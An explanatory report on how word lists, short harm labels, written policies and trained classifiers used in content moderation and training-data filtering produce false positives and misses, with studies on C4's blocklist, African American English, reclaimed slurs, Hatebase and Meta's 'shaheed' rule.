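# How hand-written harm vocabularies shape what AI classifiers block and miss

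## What a harm vocabulary is and how a filter's errors are counted

Automatic content filters help determine which posts stay on a social media platform, which documents go into an AI model's training data, and which messages pass into and out of a chatbot. Each filter depends on a harm vocabulary, a hand-written set of words, labels or definitions that defines what counts as harmful. It may be a list of banned words, a few short labels, or a policy several pages long.

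A list of slurs can flag harmless sentences and miss hateful ones. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of each among its test cases for hate speech detectors. "I had this queer feeling we were being watched" is harmless, but a list that includes "queer" flags it. When "I'd rather die than date" ends with the name of a group such as immigrants, the sentence is hateful, but the same list misses it because it contains no slur or swear word.

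In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran an existing lexicon of offensive words over the HateCheck cases. It flagged 52.7% of the harmless cases that resemble hate and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones that use no slur, profanity or open insult. The cases are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary posts. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds moderation systems.

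### The three forms

A word list, also called a blocklist or lexicon, is a harm vocabulary that software matches literally. It flags any text containing a listed word, whatever else the text contains. Engineers and researchers write these lists or borrow them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how a list first used to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocompletions was later used to decide which web pages entered C4, a large training corpus. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) names word lists as one of the three usual ways of cleaning training data, along with filtering by web address and by classifier. Researchers still write such lists by hand. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they used entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to remove text about AI turning against people. They wanted the list to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labelled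 sample of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data. It also caught material on ecology and government.

Short labels and written policies are both harm descriptions, which are texts in ordinary language that a model interprets instead of matching letter by letter. A short label is a word or phrase that names a kind of harm. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) lists 17 such labels for unsafe content, including "sexual" and "explicit content", in the filter that Stable Diffusion's developers gave the image generator. A model turns the image and each label into strings of numbers, and software measures how close the image's string is to each label's. Each label has its own cut-off, such as 0.18 for "sexual" and 0.19 for "explicit content". The filter is called zero-shot because it applies the labels without training on labelled examples of each category. All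 17 labels concern nudity or sex, so none would match a picture of a massacre.

A written policy sets out definitions and exceptions in full sentences. Platforms write policies for posts, and software developers write them for chatbots. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people with a protected characteristic such as race or religion. It allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, provided the intention is clear. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a developer's policy along with a user's message, a model's reply or a whole conversation, and classify the text under that policy. Guard models, which are language models tuned to judge text against written harm categories, often come with a policy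 that their makers chose. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), platforms are moving to both kinds of model as Perspective API, a widely used scoring service for toxic language, shuts down.

The trained classifier fits this scheme only partly. It is a model that learned to separate harmful from harmless text using examples that people labelled. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is never given the policy. Annotators apply the policy to thousands of examples, and training finds a boundary that reproduces their labels. The harm vocabulary still affects the classifier through the annotators and through whatever search collected the examples.

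### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter flags. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Many filters produce a score, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which an item is flagged. Chance and Chang used 0.7 for Perspective API and 0.5 for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. A higher threshold reduces wrong flags, but it can also reduce correct ones, so misses rise or at best stay the same. A word list has no threshold, but lengthening it has much the same effect as lowering a threshold. When Sabadin and colleagues kept very common words in their English lexicon, misses fell from 60.7% to 45.7% and wrong flags rose from 52.7% to 70.2%.

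Meta made the opposite trade. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then required more confidence before a removal and said that mistakes had halved. Social Media Today pointed out that fewer mistaken removals can also mean more harmful content stays up.

The number of errors a filter makes depends on both the filter and how common harmful posts are. For example, suppose 2% of the 100,000 posts on a hypothetical platform are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful posts and flags 5% of the rest.

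| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Precision is 1,800 out of 6,700, or about 27%. Nearly three of every four flags are wrong, even with a 5% false positive rate, because harmless posts are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. In general, if p is the harmful share, r the recall and f the false positive rate, precision equals pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The filter classifies about 94.9% of posts correctly, while a filter that flagged nothing would classify about 98% correctly.

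The real share of harmful content can be far below 2%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. At 0.2%, the invented filter would make 180 correct flags and 4,990 wrong ones, a precision of about 3.5%. Meta reports much higher precision, around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, for removals by software and human reviewers together. To reach 91% even at a 2% harmful share, the invented filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.2% with its recall unchanged.

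The choice of denominator can also make the same mistakes look common or rare. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten removals was a mistake, and fewer than one in every 1,000 items posted was removed by mistake. Neither figure measures how much harmful content stayed up. A global precision figure is also weighted towards whatever a platform removes most. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) puts Facebook's quarterly removals at hundreds of millions of items for spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so a filter could do badly on violence and incitement with little effect on overall precision.

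### Whose posts the errors fall on

Averages hide differences between groups of writers in the same way. Suppose that one group wrote 10% of the 98,000 harmless posts in the invented example, and that the filter flags 23% of that group's harmless posts and 3% of everyone else's. That makes 2,254 wrong flags for the group and 2,646 for everyone else. The total is 4,900, so the average is still 5%, even though the group wrote a tenth of the harmless posts and received 46% of the wrong flags.

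One way to look for such a gap is to test a filter on African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, because a harmless message should get the same result in AAE as in Standard American English. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected the idea that it is slang or broken English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared the two varieties using safeguards on text-to-image generators. One safeguard, PromptGuard, intervened on 43.58% of harmless AAE prompts, 23.42 percentage points more than for Standard American English. Another, SLD, intervened on 0.58% of harmless AAE prompts and showed no such penalty. Typos of comparable size did not account for the dialect gaps, so unfamiliar spelling is probably not the whole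 explanation.

Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "transgender". They are plain descriptions, but they appear in a lot of abuse because people who attack a group also name it. Some common blocklists include them. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives an example that one of these lists would catch, a question about whether gays and lesbians lack political power. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the false positive rate separately for tweets with neutral identity terms, with profanity, and with slurs or other possibly offensive names for groups. Their baseline classifier labelled 94.21% of all tweets correctly. Among harmless tweets, it flagged 10.24% of those with a neutral identity term and 64.72% of those with profanity.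 The rate was 85.71% for those with slurs or other possibly offensive names, but that figure is based on very few harmless tweets, because nearly all 553 tweets with such names were labelled toxic.

A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the group it once insulted use to express pride or closeness. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish the two uses, giving "queer" as an example of pride and the n-word as an example of camaraderie within a group. The same words can be an attack from one speaker and affection from another, and the text often doesn't show who is speaking. A word list can't tell the two apart. A written policy can include an exception for reclaimed uses, but the exception may not be applied. In *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered five posts that Meta had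 removed despite its own exception. In one, a Greek drag queen described their own walk and dress with an equivalent of the f-word. In another, an Ecuadorian user greeted a friend as "my cholo". Meta restored all five after the Board raised them. The Board does not attribute the removals to software or to reviewers.

AAE and reclaimed slurs overlap, which complicates the measurements. The blocklist behind C4 contains the same spelling of the n-word that Röttger and colleagues use in a reclaimed example. A raw gap between groups may also partly reflect which test items each group got. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one model, GLM, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the comparison kept the sentence the same and changed only the group, GLM's excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval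 from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 wrong flags were on reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. Those eight are still errors, but they suggest a problem with reclaimed slurs more than with every mention of Black people, and the two problems would need different fixes.

Small samples also produce gaps. In a simulation by Sabadin and colleagues, ten language groups all had a true error rate of 10%, but with 100 test cases each, the measured rates of the best and worst groups differed by 9.2 points on average. They also argue for reporting both kinds of error for every group. Their lexicon shows why, since in Arabic it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless look-alikes but missed every hateful case without marked vocabulary.

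### Who decides what is harmless

Calculating any of these rates requires a right answer for each item, and that answer is somebody's judgement. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision from samples that people label, sometimes with a second labeller and a third to break ties. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a dataset in which several annotators labelled each post. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

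Asking members of the affected group doesn't settle how to judge a post either, because they disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues had people from the relevant communities judge 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The study had only six to nine annotators per word, mostly recruited through AI research networks, so it can show that members disagree but not how a whole community divides.

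Some of the disagreement between annotators is related to their own beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people in the United States rated anti-Black language, African American English (AAE) and profanity. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to find the anti-Black language toxic and more likely to find AAE toxic. A filter that penalises AAE will look accurate if it is tested against labels from such people.

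Röttger and colleagues avoided much of this by leaving out contested material. They wrote no tests for humour, because the people they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful, and they dropped any case on which fewer than four of five annotators confirmed the intended label. Annotators therefore largely agreed on the labels that remain, but those labels still depend on a definition. They count as hate speech only abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it, so "I will hurt you" is a non-hateful case in their suite. Flagging it is an error under that definition, but would be correct under the harm vocabulary of a platform that bans threats.

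A filter may therefore wrongly flag a harmless post in AAE for several reasons. The software may have matched a word without regard to its use. The training examples may have come from a skewed search, or from annotators who mistook the dialect for abuse. Or the filter may have correctly applied a definition of harm that was too broad. Harm descriptions don't rely on literal matching, so they should remove the failures that come from matching words. It is much less clear that they remove failures that come from the data or the definition of harm, and sorting the known failures by source is the way to find out.

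## Word lists and whose writing they remove

Literal matching is the easiest source of error to examine, because anyone who has the list can work out what the filter will do.

### How literal matching works

A typical program converts the text to lower case, splits it into words at spaces and punctuation marks, and looks up each word in the list. *LeoProfanity*, a free filter for programmers, matches whole words and ignores capitals, so it flags "I have BoOb" and passes "Buy classic watches online".

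A cruder program uses substring matching, which searches for each listed word anywhere in the text, even inside longer words, so a list that includes "ass" flags "classic". In the best-known case, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts in April 1996, because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

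Whole-word matching avoids flagging harmless words that contain a listed term, but it catches only the exact forms on the list, so plurals, compounds and alternative spellings all need their own entries. Darius Kazemi chose substring matching for WordFilter, a tool for programs that generate text, and accepted wrong flags on words such as "homology". That trade-off is reasonable for a program that can easily generate another sentence, but worse for a forum, where a wrong flag affects something a person wrote.

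The software also needs a rule for handling matches. Some filters replace the word with asterisks. The filter behind the C4 training corpus discarded any web page that contained a listed word, which made longer pages more likely to be removed. Suppose each word of harmless writing has a chance q of being on the list, independently of the others. A text of n words then contains at least one listed word with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 10,000, the filter would flag 0.2% of harmless 20-word posts, 9.5% of harmless 1,000-word pages and 39% of harmless 5,000-word pages.

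*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives sizes for C4 that are consistent with this. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. That is 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and surviving ones about 430. The formula may not account for the whole difference, because pages full of sexual keywords may be long for other reasons.

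### What determines a list's error rates

A list flags a text exactly when the text contains a listed word. Putting that into the definitions of the two error rates gives:

- false positive rate for a group = share of the group's harmless texts that contain a listed word
- miss rate = share of harmful texts that contain no listed word

A word list removes posts based only on whether they contain listed words. If two groups write equally harmless posts under the same rule, the group whose everyday vocabulary overlaps more with the list will lose more posts.

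Take two hypothetical groups that each write 10,000 harmless posts. The list includes one slur that members of group A have reclaimed.

| Harmless posts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With any listed word | 1,200 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 2% |
| With a listed word other than the slur | 300 | 190 |
| False positive rate if the slur comes off the list | 3% | 1.9% |

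Deleting one entry, the slur, cuts the gap from 10 percentage points to 1.1. But some people use the slur as an attack. Suppose the platform also has 1,000 harmful posts, and 600 contain a listed word, including 100 whose only listed word is the slur. The miss rate is 40% with the slur on the list and 50% without it. Deleting it spares 910 harmless posts and lets through 100 more harmful ones. As long as both kinds of post use the slur, someone has to decide whether that is a good exchange.

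The two rates also depend on different sets of texts, so a lexicon can do badly on both, as the one Sabadin and colleagues tested did.

### Two lists and the people who wrote them

The word list used to clean C4, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, came from Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock images. Shutterstock says it used the list to filter search autocompletions and recommendations. It concedes that the choice of words is subjective and says it was guided by the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It also invites readers to add words, particularly in languages other than English.

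The word list is a sensible filter for a search box's suggestions, because a user can still type "sex" if the software never suggests it. When Colin Raffel and colleagues built C4, they applied the same list to web pages and deleted every page that contained a listed word. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, so it could remove a page of medical advice along with a page of pornography. T5, a language model that used C4, took its vocabulary of word pieces from the cleaned text, and as a result it splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

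Other programmers borrowed the list for survey tools, map editing and website filters. According to *LDNOOBW V2*, an extension of the list, nobody maintains the original any more. The extension merges many lists from the web and has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers say it still needs review by native speakers. A developer who installs it may therefore be blocking words that no speaker of the language has checked.

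Hatebase began as a crowdsourced database meant to help governments, charities and researchers anticipate regional violence, according to Global Voices' *Say What?! Website Collects Hate Speech for Genocide Prevention* (2013). Contributors uploaded terms and "sightings", which were reports of where someone had used them. Its founder, Timothy Quinn, compared it to a layer of traffic data on a city map. The Sentinel Project, which ran Hatebase, reported in *hate in every language we need your help* (2018) that by October 2018 the database had more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages and over 650,000 sightings. The project was asking native speakers to volunteer as little as an hour to identify more vocabulary.

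Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* gave contributors who were unsure about a term four questions to consider: whether it refers to a specific group, whether someone could use it with malicious intent, whether objective sources document it, and whether finding it in a random tweet would be potentially meaningful. The second question sets a low bar because malicious use only has to be possible, not common. A reclaimed slur passes easily, and so may an ordinary word with an insulting second sense. Including such terms does little damage on a map of warning signs, where an analyst can look at totals and trends. But Hatebase also invited companies to download the terms and compare them with users' posts, where any harmless use could be wrongly flagged.

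Hatebase's makers knew about the problem. Asked whether context matters more than vocabulary, they called vocabulary "low-hanging fruit" and said they hoped to broaden their approach over time. They made little progress because the project closed in 2022. Hatebase deleted its user data and withdrew the service that supplied terms to other software, but kept the website online as an archive.

### What the list removed from C4

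For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and his co-authors rebuilt C4 with and without the Shutterstock list and compared the two versions. They could not know who had written each page and thought it ethically questionable to guess, so they estimated each page's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model uses US census data to link words to the racial and ethnic make-up of the places where people tweeted them. It gives each text four probabilities: AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English, and a remaining category that its makers had intended for Asian-aligned English. The team assigned each page to the most probable category.

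| Estimated dialect | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of the pages fell into the White-aligned category, 0.09% into the Hispanic-aligned one and 0.07% into AAE.

The 42% is a removal rate, not a false positive rate, because nobody sorted the AAE pages into harmful and harmless ones. The list might have removed more of them because more of them were pornographic or hateful. For that to explain the whole gap, about 38% of all AAE pages would have to be harmful, assuming the list removed every harmful AAE page and removed harmless ones at 6.2%, the overall rate for White-aligned pages. That would be an extraordinary share for ordinary writing in any dialect, but less so if many of the pages are spam that the model mislabeled as AAE. The plausibility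 of this explanation therefore depends heavily on how accurate the dialect labels are.

To see what the removed pages were about, the team also took 100,000 of them at random and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by their distinctive words. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The other 69% still included harmful pages, since some clusters consisted of hate speech, and a cluster on a respectable topic can include an offensive page. But the list was made to keep embarrassing suggestions out of an image search and mainly targeted obscenity, while most of the pages it removed from C4 were about other subjects.

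The team searched for 22 sets of identity terms and measured how much more often each set appeared on removed pages than chance would predict. The words for sexual orientations had the strongest association with removal, ahead of those for races and ethnic groups. "Heterosexual" was among them, which suggests that the list was catching pages that discuss sexuality, whichever orientation they mention. If the software splits words at hyphens, the word "sex" in "same-sex marriage" may be enough to remove an article on the subject.

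In a hand check of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, which suggests they were removed by mistake. The sample was small, apparently 50 pages for each word, so the true shares could plausibly be 13 to 35% for "lesbian" and 24 to 50% for "gay". Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list's users wanted to exclude, but the rest included pages about same-sex relationships, such as marriage and dating.

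Dodge's team recommended against using blocklists to build training corpora from the web. They expected models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly on writing by and about minorities. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test it by training models on the two versions of C4.

### How far to trust the dialect labels

The dialect model learned from tweets, and most web pages are written differently. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of AAE check the model's labels on a total of 1,054 texts from C4. The annotators found identifiable features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts where the model gave a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, whose names presumably appeared in the training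 tweets.

The removal rate of 42% therefore describes pages that the model labelled AAE, and perhaps fewer than half of those contain any AAE, so it is a shaky estimate of how the list affected people who write in the dialect. The effect on them may still have been large, and Deas and colleagues found some grammatical evidence of this. They used a second model to look for 17 constructions found in AAE, such as "he be driving" and the omission of "is" in "he at home". The list lowered the frequency of all 17. Omission of "is" had been the most common in the unfiltered text and became much less prominent after filtering. Since such features vary by region and class, the list may have affected some AAE speakers more than others. The second model wasn't developed for web text either, but its errors should at least differ from those of a model that looks at vocabulary.

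Deas and colleagues found that applying the list cut the number of C4 pages labelled AAE from 447,032 to 280,604, a drop of 37%, which is close to the earlier estimate. Even before they applied it, such pages made up only 0.11% of the corpus, so a corpus builder who dropped the list would keep more AAE but still have very little of it. In the main corpora they examined, the share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages they used as a baseline. They think the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, because natural AAE speech seldom appears on the web in written form.

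Annotators judged 51% of the filtered C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have a human author, and others came from corporate accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the pages labelled AAE shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics.

The list removed some of the material it was meant to remove. The annotators found fewer AAE texts that were inappropriate for a language model to generate, and fewer that reinforced stereotypes, in the filtered version of C4 than in the unfiltered one. They still rated 28.9% of the AAE texts in the filtered version inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyped. Many of these contained variant spellings of listed words or words that the writers had partly masked, which a filter that matches only exact spellings would be expected to miss. The percentages are rough because the annotators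 barely agreed with one another on either question.

Replacing the list with a model doesn't necessarily help. Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters, which score text for language, toxicity or quality, on samples from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove text labelled AAE than text labelled White-aligned. However, Deas and colleagues chose texts to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 0.8, and native speakers had rejected most of its labels in that range on C4. Some of those filters may therefore have been reacting to keyword spam. In a separate test on more reliable sources, 11 of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of AAE conversation than AAE tweets or hip hop lyrics, so the filters may have penalised informal or musical writing as much as the dialect itself.

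### One word with several meanings

Word-based rules also cause trouble on social media, where a single entry can affect a whole language community. The Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", can honour someone who died in a war, an accident or a natural disaster, and it is also a given name. Meta classed the word as praise when someone applied it to a person on the company's unpublished list of dangerous individuals, and removed posts for that alone. Meta's rules otherwise let people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn those individuals, but the company did not apply these exceptions to posts with the word.

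This rule was narrower than a plain word list because it prohibited "shaheed" only when the word was used about certain people. But it was still literal. The rest of the post made no difference, so a news report of a militant's death could break the rule in the same way as a tribute to him.

Meta tried to revise the rule in 2020, could not agree internally, and asked the Oversight Board for advice in February 2023. Meta said that "shaheed" probably led to more removals under its content rules than any other word or phrase. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024), the Board concluded that the ban was too broad and disproportionately affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word. The Board had no error rate to cite and relied on the word's many meanings and on Meta's admission that it might be removing a significant amount of speech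 that praised nobody.

Meta defended the ban because extremists use the word to glorify attackers, and reviewers who handle huge numbers of posts can't easily establish what each writer intended. The Board answered that Meta's other rules already prohibited glorifying such people or inciting violence. It recommended removing a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or includes one of three signals of violence: an image of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an event that Meta has designated as violent. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation should apply.

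Meta had proposed six signals. According to its *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), it tested the shorter set on real posts and found that this set caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. In July 2024, Meta committed to adopting the recommendation in full. The Oversight Board welcomed the end of "what has effectively been a blanket ban".

Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that after the change, the Board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. The increase is consistent with fewer wrongful removals, though changes in the news could also have caused it. The count also doesn't separate news reports from tributes to attackers, so it doesn't show how many of the additional posts were harmless.

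### Why people still use lists

Matching words takes little computing power, which matters when filtering hundreds of millions of pages. A list is also easy to inspect. With *LeoProfanity*, a developer can print every entry and delete one with a single command, and the deletion changes the outcome only for texts that contain no other listed word. The same text always gets the same result, and a moderator can tell a user which word triggered the filter. Dodge's team and Deas's team could both measure what the C4 list had removed because they could run the list themselves.

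The damage from a wrong match depends on what the software does next. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, suggests using lists to screen usernames and to flag posts for human review. Its resources include the Shutterstock list and a list of slurs from the social network Bluesky, with a warning about unintended consequences. If a match only sends a post to a reviewer, a wrong match takes up the reviewer's time, but the post can stay up in the meantime.

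Researchers were still using word lists to clean training data in 2026, as in *Alignment Pretraining*. Older lists also continue to affect training data. Several of the corpora in the 2025 study by Deas and colleagues include C4, and that part of them lacks the pages that the Shutterstock list deleted. Some newer hate speech detectors use curated vocabularies to find suspect terms and a language model to judge the context. Sabadin and colleagues also used a word list in 2026, as a baseline for comparison with guard models.

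Researchers have also used word lists to find posts for people to label. Hateful posts are rare, so to collect training examples for a classifier, researchers searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase. The words on that list then shaped what the classifier learned.

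## Classifiers trained on posts that word lists had gathered

Researchers hoped that trained classifiers would fix the most obvious fault of word lists, which is that a list treats every use of a word alike. Most tweets containing "bird" are harmless, as any reader can see, and a classifier trained on readers' labels should learn this without a special rule. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) reported that people who read tweets containing terms from the Hatebase word list judged only 5% to be hate speech. That share is the list's precision as a detector of hate speech.

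Earlier classifiers had a different problem. Their training labels often lumped swearing together with hatred. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2013 study of anti-Black tweets in which offensive words were the reason for 86% of the "racist" labels. They therefore added a middle category for language that is offensive but not hateful. Other researchers used their dataset widely, and it shows how a word list can influence a classifier through its training data. Most of the classifiers trained on it and on similar datasets between 2017 and 2021 were far simpler than the language models now used as filters, so their error rates don't describe those models.

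### From Hatebase terms to a classifier

The team searched Twitter for Hatebase terms and found 33,458 users who had written them. They downloaded those users' timelines, a total of 85.4 million tweets, and drew about 25,000 at random from the tweets that contained a Hatebase term. Workers on CrowdFlower, a site that pays people for small tasks, labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. At least three workers read each tweet, and the majority decided its label. The team told them to think about context and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. The published dataset has 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither.

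The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives every word and short phrase a weight for each label and adds up the weights of those that appear in a tweet:

score for a label = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x measures how prominent a term is in the tweet, w is the term's weight, and b is a constant. Training raises a term's weight for "hate speech" if the term appears mostly in tweets that people labelled that way, and lowers it if the term appears mostly elsewhere. The software picks the label with the highest probability. The team also included features such as sentiment and readability, but the classifier still relied heavily on a vocabulary. Unlike a word list, this vocabulary gave each term a weight learned from labelled tweets.

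This corrected some of Hatebase's mistakes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a similar model on the same tweets and found that the Hatebase terms "bird", "charlie" and "yankees" had negative weights for the harmful labels, because the model had learned that these words were usually harmless.

Davidson and colleagues report an overall precision of 0.91 for their classifier, but for the hate label, precision was only 0.44 and recall was 0.61. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 13 to 1, so mislabelling 5% of them produced about 960 false hate labels, more than the roughly 870 hateful tweets the classifier caught. The classifier also missed hate speech that used none of the words it weighted heavily. For example, it labelled as neither hateful nor offensive a tweet declaring that anyone who wasn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant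 had no right to be alive in the United States.

### What the search left out

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) checked three datasets against 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words. The first was the Davidson dataset. The second, which Founta and colleagues published in 2018, combines a large random sample of tweets with tweets that were negative in tone and contained an offensive word. The third, AbuseEval, came from less direct searches, for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control".

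| Dataset | Tweets with a listed word | Labelled harmless, with a listed word | Labelled harmless, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 99% | 16% | 78% |
| Founta | 32% | 17% | 92% |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 28% | 74% |

In the Davidson and Founta datasets, about five out of six tweets with a listed word are labeled harmful, so a model that flags tweets for the word alone will be right most of the time during training. The Davidson dataset also has very few examples of hatred without a listed word (22 of its 1,430 hateful tweets), as one would expect from a search for slurs.

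A keyword search doesn't necessarily distort how a word is used. A random draw from all the tweets that contain a word keeps its real mix of harmless and harmful uses. Adding a condition on tone, as Founta's team did, changes the mix. Suppose a slur appears in 1,000 tweets, 900 harmless and 100 hostile, and that 200 of the harmless ones and all the hostile ones sound negative. A search for negative tweets with the slur returns 300, and the harmless share drops from 90% to 67%. If annotators then mislabel half of the harmless ones, it drops to 33%, and the slur has become a good predictor of a harmful label. (These figures are invented.)

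Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a language model released in 2018, on both the Founta and Davidson datasets. Surprisingly, the version trained on Founta's data wrongly flagged harmless uses of listed words more often than the version trained on Davidson's. The random tweets in the Founta dataset may explain this, since most are harmless and contain no listed word, which makes listed words a stronger sign of harm. In the Davidson data nearly every tweet contains a listed word, so the presence of one does little to separate harmful tweets from harmless ones, and the model has to learn which words matter. Yin and Zubiaga also give some credit to Davidson's instruction to look beyond individual words.

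Davidson's search removed nearly every tweet without a listed word, which had a large effect on African American English (AAE). In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) examined tweets by people who mostly write in language associated with Black neighbourhoods. About 2.25% contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a", and 1.7% contained the b-word. A search for words like these collects a small and unusual part of what AAE speakers write and leaves out their tweets about work, food or the weather. In the resulting training data, the spelling and grammar of AAE appear mostly in tweets that people have labelled offensive.

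Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, compared how often tweets in African American English (AAE) and other tweets were labeled toxic. In the Davidson dataset, annotators had labeled 98% of the AAE tweets and 80% of the others toxic (hateful or offensive). A model trained on that data had about 100 AAE tweets labeled non-toxic to learn from, out of 4,878. The toxic shares were 84% and 26% in the Founta dataset, and 50% and 24% in a dataset by Golbeck and colleagues, which had only 92 AAE tweets.

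### Dialect gaps in five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a separate logistic regression on each of five Twitter datasets, all gathered partly through word searches. Waseem and Hovy built one by searching for 17 terms they considered hateful. Waseem built another by relabelling and extending that collection with help from feminist and anti-racist activists. Golbeck's team used ten keywords and phrases to gather a third. The other two were the Davidson and Founta datasets.

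The researchers selected test tweets with the same dialect model that Dodge's team later applied to C4, but they classified writers instead of single texts. This gave them 1.1 million "Black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each classifier assigned to each label.

| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
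|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only label clearly given more often to white-aligned tweets was racism in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which the classifier gave to 0.3% of them and 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets.

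As with the removal rates for C4, some of the gap could reflect real differences in abuse, because nobody had labelled the test tweets. The researchers expected any real difference in racist speech to be in the opposite direction, since Black people are often its targets, but they couldn't rule out this explanation.

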